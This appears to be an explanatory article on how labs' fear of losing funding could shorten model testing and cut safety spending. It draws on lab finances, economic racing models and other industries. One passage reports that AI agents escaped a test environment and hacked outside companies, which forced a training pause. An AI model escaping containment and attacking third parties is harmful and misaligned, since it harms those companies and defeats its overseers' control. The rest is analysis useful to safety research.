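# How expected funding downturns affect AI labs' release dates and safety spending

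## How AI labs are funded, and how a closing window could change a release date

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Building such models costs more than most labs earn, so they depend on investors, lenders and business partners. A funding window is a period when these backers will supply large sums on terms a lab accepts. It can close when interest rates rise, share prices fall, or investors lose faith in the product.

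An expected downturn is a lab's belief that the funding window will close or narrow. This belief could lead the lab to release its next model sooner, test it for less time and cut its safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power it gives to testing models, making them safe and monitoring them. It could also have the opposite effect. These effects are hard to study partly because, from outside, a lab that fears running short of money looks much like one that has already run short. Both also look like a lab under rivalry, which is pressure to release that comes from what competitors do, whatever the state of funding.

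### What the money buys

Most of the money buys computing power, or "compute", which is time on specialised chips in large data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Of the $9.7 billion, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion to compute for inference (running finished models for customers), and $2.9 billion to salaries and everything else. These figures are based on press reports, but spending looks similar at two smaller Chinese labs that published detailed accounts. Research compute was 45% of costs at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, compared with 42% at Anthropic.

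Only a small share of research compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that these runs accounted for roughly $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

A lab has to order compute well before it knows how much it can sell. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described how excess capacity erodes a lab's margins, while a shortage drives customers to competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold annually, and on the same trend it would want $1 trillion a year of compute by the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei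 said, nothing could keep the company from bankruptcy. A lab therefore orders less compute than its own forecasts might justify, and still carries some risk of bankruptcy.

The order is a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing power in future years. By October 2026, Anthropic had signed at least $475 billion of these with cloud providers, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic owes much of that even if its customers use very little, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. Fortune (2025) put OpenAI's commitments at up to $1.4 trillion over eight years.

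Contracts on this scale make runway, the usual measure of financial health, misleading. Runway is how long a company can keep operating on its cash at its current rate of loss. OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026), so its runway depends on how much it can raise. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Because it isn't losing cash, its runway has no limit. But if revenue stalled while the contracts kept falling due, it could quickly start losing cash and its runway would become limited.

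### Where the money comes from

In an investment round, a lab sells new shares to venture funds, state funds or other companies at an agreed valuation. Anthropic raised $30 billion this way in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. Each round sets a new price for the lab's shares, so rounds give an early sign that the funding window is narrowing. In October 2026, OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

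Cloud companies sell computing power to AI labs and often own part of them. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Some of a partner's investment can come back to it as payment for servers, which gives it a reason to keep funding a lab when a purely financial investor would stop.

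Debt has become important more recently. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one arrangement. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who have no such cover and are repaid last, charge 8.5% interest, while most of those with cover charge 5.75%.

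Epoch AI concludes from this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for 2026, though the evidence comes from one fast-growing company during a boom, and a supplier had to guarantee most of the money. The lenders also pay out in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, so if the funding window closed, the next order of chips would probably be at risk before this one.

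A lab can also sell shares to the public through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Before an IPO in the United States, a company files an S-1, which must list the risks to investors. When it submitted its draft in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that the offering would "depend on market conditions and other factors". That wording is standard, but a lab planning a listing does have to care about the state of the market in particular months. It may also have to consider other large listings around the same time. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Anthropic's IPO could be one of three American listings above $1 trillion in a single year, and that no US exchange had ever had a listing that large.

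Google and Meta can pay for their AI work out of their other businesses, but that money is limited. Epoch AI found that across Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, capital spending was growing about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%. If those trends continue, capital spending will exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. All five companies remain profitable, but Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. A rich parent therefore reduces a lab's dependence on outside money but doesn't eliminate it.

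### From the end of training to release

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. Engineers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. During this later stage, they reach a checkpoint worth testing seriously. The lab's own staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons, and for tendencies such as deception. They add safeguards and test again, and managers decide whether to release the model. The evaluation window is the time between a model being ready to test and its release. The lab publishes a system card with the release, which reports on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a typical example.

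Outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI listed the US and UK government safety institutes and independent groups including METR and Apollo Research as outside testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades labs on safety. It had given assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside and internal tests complementary because staff know the system better and outsiders are more independent.

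Outside testers, however, depend on the labs for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers said they now get days where they used to get weeks. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage caps. Shared connections and usage caps matter when measuring how money affects safety, because a lab could reduce testing without shortening the evaluation window.

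The length of the window is hard to establish. Labs seldom publish dates for their internal tests, and there is no agreed point at which a model counts as ready. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers various snapshots of GPT-4o over several months before release, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The window is months long if counted from the first snapshot but might be only days if counted from the last. Published figures can disagree even for one group's work on one model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen found that OpenAI reported 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR reported three weeks.

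### Why an expected downturn could bring a release forward

A new model helps a lab raise money, because investors pay for growth and growth depends on how good the lab's models are. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. A lab that expects investors to leave in the spring therefore has a reason to show them its new model in the winter.

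How much reason a lab has to release early depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a lab puts the chance of the funding window closing at 2% a week. Four more weeks of testing would then mean about an 8% chance of missing the window, and if a $30 billion round depends on the release, the expected loss is about $2.3 billion. At 0.2% a week, the expected loss is about a tenth of that. These numbers are invented, and few rounds depend entirely on one release. But they suggest that a lab has little reason to drop this month's tests over a vague fear of a crash within a few years, and a strong reason if it fears one in the next few weeks.

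A new model also brings in revenue, which matters to a lab that is running out of cash. The effect looks smaller for a large lab. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $250 million a week. If a new model had raised that by a tenth, three weeks of extra testing would have cost $75 million, and the company was losing around $1.2 billion every three weeks anyway. A delay might cost more if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. Still, the lost revenue would probably decide a release date only at a lab within weeks of running out of cash, or one with almost no other product to sell.

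A lab that has to cut its budget cannot easily cancel its compute commitments, so the cuts fall on whatever it has not contracted for, including safety staff and payments to outside testers. Fewer testers also means a shorter or less thorough testing period. The effect on compute for testing depends on what caused the downturn. Amodei pointed out that a lab fixes its total compute in advance, so weaker customer demand leaves more of it for research and stronger demand leaves less. If customers leave, a lab could have idle chips on which testing costs almost nothing extra. If investors withdraw while customers keep buying, every hour of testing competes with paying work, and the lab is much more tempted to cut testing.

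### Why it could push a release back

Less money means less compute, which delays models. But final training runs take only a small part of research compute, so a lab short of money could cut its experiments and still finish the model it has under way. An expected downturn might then bring the next release forward and delay the one after it. An observer who looked only at the next release would miss that delay.

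Weaker competitors may also drop out. Amodei gave a competitor's possible bankruptcy as one reason not to match its spending. The same reasoning applies to release dates, because a lab with large reserves loses less by waiting if it expects some competitors to drop out. This helps only labs that expect to survive, and the others may rush their releases.

Finally, an accident does more harm to a lab when money is hard to replace. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A lab with plenty of cash can absorb such a pause, but one that needs to close a funding round that month may be unable to. It can't count on insurance either. *Anthropic's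 S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Fear of an accident should restrain a lab that expects to survive, but it has much less effect on one that expects to fail anyway. Formal models of racing treat that case more exactly.

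### Telling fear of a downturn from rivalry

Executives tend not to separate financial pressure from competitive pressure. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Amodei said in an interview reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He has also said that if Anthropic sat out the competition it would "lose and stop existing as a company." There he refers to both money and competitors, but doesn't imply that Anthropic expected investors to withdraw. Outside analysts can be just as vague. Epoch AI thinks "strong market pressures" probably kept OpenAI from spending longer on training GPT-5, but the phrase could refer to pressure from competitors, investors or customers.

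Evidence that an expected downturn changed a lab's testing should include a statement, made at the time, that the lab expected a downturn, preferably in a document not written for the public. A warning in an S-1 is weak evidence, since companies must list their risks whether or not they expect them. Statements about competitors are far easier to find. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development, and they named "intense competitive pressure" as the obstacle to any lab slowing down alone.

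It would also help to study a funding shock that a competitor did not cause. Anthropic's slow third quarter does not qualify, because better models at OpenAI were part of the cause. A rise in interest rates or a general fall in share prices would be a better case. Such shocks affect every lab at once, so the useful comparison is between labs that need outside money soon and labs that do not. If both groups shorten their tests by the same amount, funding is probably not the reason.

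The last requirement is a dated change in testing. The change has to come after the lab starts to believe that funding will tighten and, if fear rather than an actual shortage is the cause, before the money stops. Testing times before and after the change have to be measured from the same starting point, and the models have to be comparable. For instance, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than its existing Claude Fable 5, and a lab might reasonably test such a model for less time regardless of its finances.

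## What economic models predict when racers expect the money to stop

Testing a model for another week lowers the risk of an accident, but it also gives a competitor another week to release first and investors another week to leave. The best release date depends on how fast each of these risks changes. The example below, which uses made-up numbers and does not come from any published model, shows that an expected downturn can make the best date earlier or later.

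### How long should a lab test?

Suppose a lab has a model ready and tests it for t weeks before release. The release is worth V only if no rival has released a similar model and the funding window is still open. If the hazard rate is r per week for a rival release and h per week for the window closing, the chance that neither has happened after t weeks is e^(−(r+h)t).

Without any testing, the lab would expect to lose L through accidents. Tests find many faults at first and fewer later, so after t weeks the expected loss is L·e^(−kt), where k is the speed at which testing removes risk. The lab releases the model in any case, so it bears this loss even if V is gone. Its expected payoff is

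V·e^(−(r+h)t) − L·e^(−kt)

Waiting costs the lab (r+h)V·e^(−(r+h)t) per week in lost opportunity and saves it kL·e^(−kt) per week in accidents. The lab should keep testing until the two are equal, which happens at

t = ln[kL / ((r+h)V)] / (k − r − h)

This holds when testing removes risk faster than the opportunity disappears (k > r + h). If kL is no larger than (r + h)V, even the first day of testing loses more value than it saves, and the lab does best to release immediately.

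Now let V be $10 billion, let L be $4 billion and let r be 5% a week. Let k be 0.5, so each week of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

| Weekly risk that funding closes | Accident loss without testing | Best testing time | Share of accident risk left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 billion | 3.1 weeks | 21% |
| 0.2% | $4 billion | 3.0 weeks | 22% |
| 2% | $4 billion | 2.4 weeks | 30% |
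| 5% | $4 billion | 1.7 weeks | 42% |
| 5% | $8 billion | 3.5 weeks | 18% |

A 5% weekly chance of closure nearly halves the testing time and doubles the risk left at release. But 5% a week is extreme, since it implies a 93% chance of closure within a year. At 0.2% a week, or about 10% a year, the lab cuts testing by only half a day.

In the last row, the downturn also makes accidents more expensive, because lost money is harder to replace. If the expected loss doubles, the lab tests for longer than it would with no risk of closure. An increase of about 70% cancels out the effect of the closure risk. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether an expected downturn shortens testing.

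Other changes could strengthen the case for an early release. If a funding round depends on the new model, the release is worth more than usual. With a 5% risk of closure and the original accident loss, the lab does best to release without testing if V rises to $20 billion. Dismissing testers has a similar effect because each week of testing then achieves less. If k halves to 0.25, the lab again releases at once. Without any risk of closure, the same loss of testers would make the lab test slightly longer, for 3.5 weeks, to make up for the slower work. A lab that cuts its safety staff while it fears for its funding therefore has two mutually reinforcing reasons to shorten its tests.

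These results depend somewhat on the assumption that the lab releases the model even after losing V. If it cancels the release, and so avoids the accident loss, the three main cases give 3.0, 1.8 and 3.1 weeks. The pattern is the same, although the doubled accident loss now only just offsets the risk of closure.

The formula contains r and h only as a sum. A lab that sees a 10% weekly chance of a rival's release and no funding risk will therefore test for as long as a lab that sees a 5% weekly chance of each. This means that an observer can't tell from the length of the tests whether the lab shortened them because of rivals or funding risk.

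### A known closing date and a constant risk of closure

The analysis so far assumes that the funding window is equally likely to close in any week. If a lab instead knows the date, for example because it has scheduled a share sale, the effects are different.

Suppose everyone knows that funding will close at the end of week T. If a lab's best testing time is shorter than T weeks, the deadline doesn't affect when it releases. If it's longer, the lab releases just before the deadline, because a later release is worth nothing. The exception is a lab whose expected accident loss from releasing then exceeds the value of the release, which lets the deadline pass without releasing.

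The next table compares three labs that differ only in how much they would lose from accidents. The rival's hazard rate is 5% a week throughout.

| Accident loss without testing | No closure | Funding closes after week 2 | 5% weekly risk of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks | released at once |
| $4 billion | 3.1 weeks | 2 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| $8 billion | 4.6 weeks | 2 weeks | 3.5 weeks |

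If labs know when funding will stop, releases bunch just before that date. The lab that would have tested longest cuts its testing the most, while the least cautious lab doesn't change its plans. A constant risk of closure doesn't bunch releases, but it shortens every lab's tests, in this model slightly more at the least cautious lab than at the others. A cluster of releases just before a funding date, with unusually short tests at the labs that normally test longest, would therefore suggest that the deadline affected their decisions. The effect of fearing a crash at some unknown time would be much harder to detect.

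A date that the lab knows well in advance may do less harm than the table suggests, because the lab can finish training earlier, or train a smaller model, and keep its full testing time. The date causes trouble mainly when training takes longer than planned or the lab learns of it late.

A lab may have scheduled a share sale and also fear that the market will fall before then. In the example, that fear shortens the middle lab's tests to 1.7 weeks, and the scheduled date then makes no further difference.

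### When the winner takes most of the prize

The example treats the rival's release as a random event, whereas published models of racing treat rivals as decision-makers who respond to each other. None of the models below includes funding that can run out, and any deadline in them comes from a rival. Most can still represent an expected downturn as a change in a quantity they already include.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets it out with explicit payoffs. Each team's capability reflects its talent, money and other resources, and is drawn at random between zero and a maximum. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest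 score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that no disaster happens. In a disaster, every team gets nothing.

The winner's level of safety depends on how badly the teams want to avoid losing, which the model represents as "enmity", e. Enmity is 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster and 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up. If e is 1, the leader can trade its whole advantage for safety but no more, because the runner-up would give up all its own safety to win.

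The average risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n+1)), where n is the number of teams and μ is the maximum capability, as long as μ is no larger than e. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 83%. Such figures are far too stylised to be forecasts, but they do show which way an expected downturn would push:

- A lab that would go bankrupt if it lost has more reason to fear losing. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from 67% to 83%.
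- A shortage of money that brings all the teams' capabilities closer together shrinks the leader's advantage. If the maximum capability halves to 0.25, the risk rises from 83% to 92%.
- A downturn that removes a team lowers the risk. Going from three teams to two reduces it from 88% to 83%.

The total effect therefore depends on which labs the downturn hurts. If it mostly hurts labs that are already behind, the leader's advantage grows, and the leader can take more safety precautions. But the teams in this model make a single decision, so the model can't show whether they would release before a particular date.

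Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds time to the analysis by modeling two players who race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The probability that a player's system is safe rises with the time the player spends on safety research, following the same kind of curve as in the example above. The first to deploy takes most of the value, but an unsafe system ruins both players equally, whoever deployed it.

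A player deploys once leading pays better than following. The expected cost of ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect that choice. Suppose deployment costs 1, the follower would get a tenth of the prize, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. A player then deploys when the prize is worth at least 2.5. But if ruin costs 10, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 13.3, and if ruin costs 20, only above 24.4. Between 2.5 and the break-even point, players deploy even though they expect to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

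Tan's result limits which accident losses a lab will count in the testing example. Lawsuits, lost customers and forced pauses give a lab a reason to keep testing because they fall on the lab that released the model. Harm that it would suffer equally from a rival's accident may not give it that reason. Bankruptcy limits the loss further, since a lab can't lose more than it has. In the table above, a lab that expects to fail and counts only $2 billion of a possible $4 billion loss releases at once when the weekly risk of closure is 5%.

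The cancellation depends on Tan's strong assumption that when one player holds back, its rival still deploys at the same moment, with a system just as likely to fail. If holding back led the rival to test longer too, waiting would reduce the shared risk and the cost of ruin would no longer cancel out. Tan does allow the players to differ in how safe they think their systems are. A player that considers its own system safer has an additional reason to go first, which grows stronger as the possible disaster gets worse.

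In Tan's model, an expected downturn could either speed up or delay deployment. If investors will fund only the winner, the follower's share of the market falls. Reducing that share from a quarter to zero lowers the threshold value at which players deploy from 4 to 2, so they deploy sooner. If money is expensive, deployment costs more. Doubling that cost doubles the threshold, so they deploy later.

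### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

The models so far predict the direction of effects but not their realistic size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate realistic sizes. It models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Faster research shortens the takeoff period but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate.

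A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period by a minimum amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. If all three labs move at the speed that is best for them jointly, their hurdle is 0.25% a month, which is the cost of receiving profits later. A racing lab's hurdle is 8.3% a month. This includes the same 0.25 points for delayed profits, 0.5 points because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and 7.5 points from the contest for commercial leadership.

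Racing labs put 50% of their compute into research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the common speed, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If each lab still chose its own speed but arriving early no longer helped it win, the figures would be 55 months and 12%.

Much of this result follows from the model's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to put 50% of their compute into research, so the contest accounts for whatever the other forces do not. The contest's share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common speed, but removing it second closes only 39%. If the chance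 of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average over the two orders is 44%. Gan's model therefore supports the view that rivalry is a major cause of hurry, but it does not establish how large a share rivalry has.

In Gan's model, labs can't run out of money, and revenue from customers doesn't affect their choices. But a constant risk of closure is easy to add, because losing everything at some rate per month has the same effect on a lab's payoff as discounting the future at that rate. A risk of 1% a month, or about 11% a year, raises the racing hurdle by 3 points, from 8.3% to about 11.3%. The increase is three times the risk because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the weight of any private reason to hurry. Gan finds that with four labs, a hurdle of 10.6% already drives research to its upper limit of 95% of compute, with an 81% chance of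 catastrophe. So in this calibration, a fairly modest fear of losing funding would probably have a similar effect to adding a fourth competitor.

A downturn that lowers valuations works differently. Each lab in the model competes for a prize and also has an existing business to lose. Gan reports results for several ratios of the two, and these show what different downturns would do:

| What the downturn does | Compute put into research | Chance of catastrophe |
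|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| Cuts the prize by two-thirds | 8% | 49% |
| Cuts the existing business by two-thirds | 95% | 81% |

If a downturn cuts the winner's expected profits and what labs have to lose by the same proportion, the labs' behaviour doesn't change. Falling share prices could therefore slow the race if investors have lost faith in the eventual winner's profits, or speed it up if labs feel they have little left to lose.

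With two labs instead of three, research falls to 11% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. A downturn that removed a competitor could therefore reduce risk considerably, but only once that competitor had left the race or the others were confident that it would.

### Can labs hold back together?

Each lab in Gan's model picks one speed and keeps to it, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing no faster than the threshold.

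Whether firms race or pace depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, full-speed racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In between, either can happen, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one numerical example from this middle range, racing is worth 0.345 to a firm that starts slightly ahead. If that firm slows down alone until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340. Two firms that start level and both pace get 0.40 each. Both firms would be better off if they paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

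Fudenberg and Koh prove that impatience favours racing. A risk that funding will stop for both firms and end their profits has the same effect as impatience, so an expected downturn can make the firms race where pacing was possible. This is because the worst dangers of racing come late, and a firm that may not survive that long cares less about them. But if the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are above the threshold, impatience doesn't change which outcomes are possible.

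A known closing date would probably harm cooperation more than a constant risk. One way to sustain pacing in this model is for each firm to threaten to race forever if the other starts racing. That threat covers less time as the closing date approaches. In the middle range, each firm would then have reason to race shortly before the end, and since both can foresee this, they have less reason to hold back earlier. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse a known closing date, but they find a similar weakness when firms can hide their progress. The longer a new model stays secret before its release, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing.

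Two other papers by Gan contain explicit deadlines. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab must not reach any milestone more than a set number of months late, because a rival could overtake it in the meantime. Catching up later doesn't make up for a missed milestone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has only one lab and uses a deadline in place of a rival. Both papers limit a lab's delay relative to full speed, whereas a funding deadline falls on a calendar date, and a lab could meet it with a less capable model.

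In Gan's model of three labs that agree on a common speed, the chance of catastrophe is 6% if they can delay as long as they like, but 47% if they may finish no more than 12 months later than they would at full speed. The calculation would be the same if impatient investors set the limit, so even labs that trusted each other completely could lose most of the benefit of cooperating. Like Gan's other results, this one assumes that delay is extremely valuable.

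### What scarcity does to safety spending

These models mostly concern speed. Gan holds safety effort fixed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety improves at a rate the firms can't influence. Showing how scarcity affects safety spending requires a model in which labs divide a limited budget.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute at a given price and split it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster, but a more capable system can be harder to make safe. Scarce capital effectively makes compute more expensive, so the model can show how a downturn would affect this split.

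When the developers are identical, the effect of more expensive compute on safety depends on three numbers: α, the rate at which safety grows with the compute spent on it; β, the rate at which performance grows with compute; and θ, the rate at which better performance undermines safety. More expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer halves its compute budgets for safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster improve by 19%, because the less capable system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 16%, because the lost safety work matters more.

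Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, but did not prove them in general. They don't estimate θ for real AI systems, so the model doesn't determine the sign of the effect. In the model, a smaller safety budget is not in itself evidence of greater danger. A lab's product may become safer if the lab cuts performance along with safety, but not if it cuts only safety.

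Downturns also affect some labs more than others. In the same model, making compute somewhat cheaper for one developer often makes a disaster more likely, because its rivals cut safety to keep up. If the advantage is large enough, the rivals can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can be very safe. A downturn that leaves one lab slightly better funded than the rest may therefore be worse than one that leaves it far ahead. But the model doesn't cover bankruptcy, because developers can't leave the race. It also assumes a prize of fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, even a dominant developer would have reason to keep improving it.

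Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more resources can either raise or lower risk. As in the previous model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous on arrival depends on the size of the market. Below a critical size, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect to lose from it but race anyway, because letting a rival get there first would be worse. The effect of extra resources on the danger reverses at this critical size. A funding shortage would therefore always delay AGI, but would make it safer only on one side of the cutoff.

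Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous. If a downturn led labs to merge, more of the same money would go to safety. However, firms in the model decide only once, so there is no date when funding stops. An expected shortage affects them only if it changes how much they have to spend.

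### Customers who pay for safety

Some kinds of safety have a commercial return, since customers may refuse to pay for an AI that embarrasses them. Racing models usually leave this out and treat safety as a pure cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such mistakes cost the agencies money, so they invest in making the AI safer and will pay the lab more for one that is safer to begin with.

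Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits, because each gains customers from the others by having lower costs. The lab may invest too little, since it receives only part of the benefit of its safety work. It still has a reason to invest, even in the basic version of the model, where it bears no liability and suffers no harm to its reputation.

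The model has neither a race nor a deadline, but it suggests that the cause of a downturn matters for safety spending. A lab gains more from safety work when it has more customers. This incentive weakens if customers leave but survives if only investors do, and a lab that then depends on its customers for cash may give it more weight. Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors such as toxic or incorrect answers. A lab under financial pressure could therefore keep the tests that customers notice and cut tests for rare and catastrophic dangers, because few customers would notice the cuts.

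Reputation and the threat of lawsuits should discourage this to some extent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that such incentives work on companies that expect to deal with their customers and regulators for a long time. They would have less effect on a lab that expects to run out of money within months. They also depend on customers being able to judge safety, which is difficult with a complex AI system. The paper also points out that going first isn't always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that holds for AI models, rivalry gives labs less reason to rush, though they would still have a reason if an investor wanted to see a new model before a certain date.

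### Why a cut in testing may not show at first

Most of these models treat safety as a single quantity that changes as soon as spending does. Tests take longer to change, because evaluators have to build them in advance. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests for increasingly dangerous abilities. The better the tests at a given level of danger, the more likely evaluators are to notice that an AI system has reached that level.

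In one example, danger runs from 0 to 10 and evaluators want to know when a system passes a threshold of 5. With moderately good tests at every level, they have just under a 10% chance of missing this completely. If the tests become very weak above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build more, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold is also in the range with weak tests, the chance is above 80%.

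Bova and colleagues then simulate a lab that invests heavily in new tests at first and much less later. They assume that competition causes the decline, and suggest that the release dates a lab expects from its rivals could act as a "soft deadline". The calculation would be the same if a shortage of money caused the decline. In the simulation, the early tests keep working for a while, and estimates of danger even become more accurate. Then the AI systems outgrow the tests, and the estimates quickly become far too low.

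The delay makes an expected downturn's effect on safety harder to observe. A shorter evaluation window is visible as soon as the model comes out. But a lab that stops developing new tests can still run the old ones for just as long and report good results, so the gap in testing may not become apparent until several models later, when funding has already recovered.

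## Drug makers, airlines and factories: what deadlines and lack of money did to safety

Economic models don't settle whether a shortage of money makes products safer or more dangerous, so answering the question takes data. AI labs have released too few models, and disclosed too little about how they tested them, to estimate the effect directly. Other industries have better records. Many American employers must log injuries, airline crashes are hard to hide, and drug regulators publish approval dates. Economists have used such records to check whether safety got worse when companies ran short of money or when a deadline approached.

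### When companies run short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The main analysis compares each workplace with itself in other years, so permanent differences between, say, a foundry and an office don't affect the results. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation), injuries in the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

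Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's debt in the two previous years predicted injuries, while debt in the same year or later years did not. This makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. But cash reserves and cash flow, which measure a shortage of money more directly, no longer predicted injuries when the researchers compared each workplace only with itself. They don't regard this part of their work as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

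They therefore looked for events that gave some companies money, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety. They paired the workplaces each event affected with similar ones it didn't affect.

| Event | Companies affected | Effect on injuries of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | Affected companies may differ in ways the data don't show |
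| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due in 2008 | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Changes in oil prices, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% fewer when prices rose | Only 19 companies |

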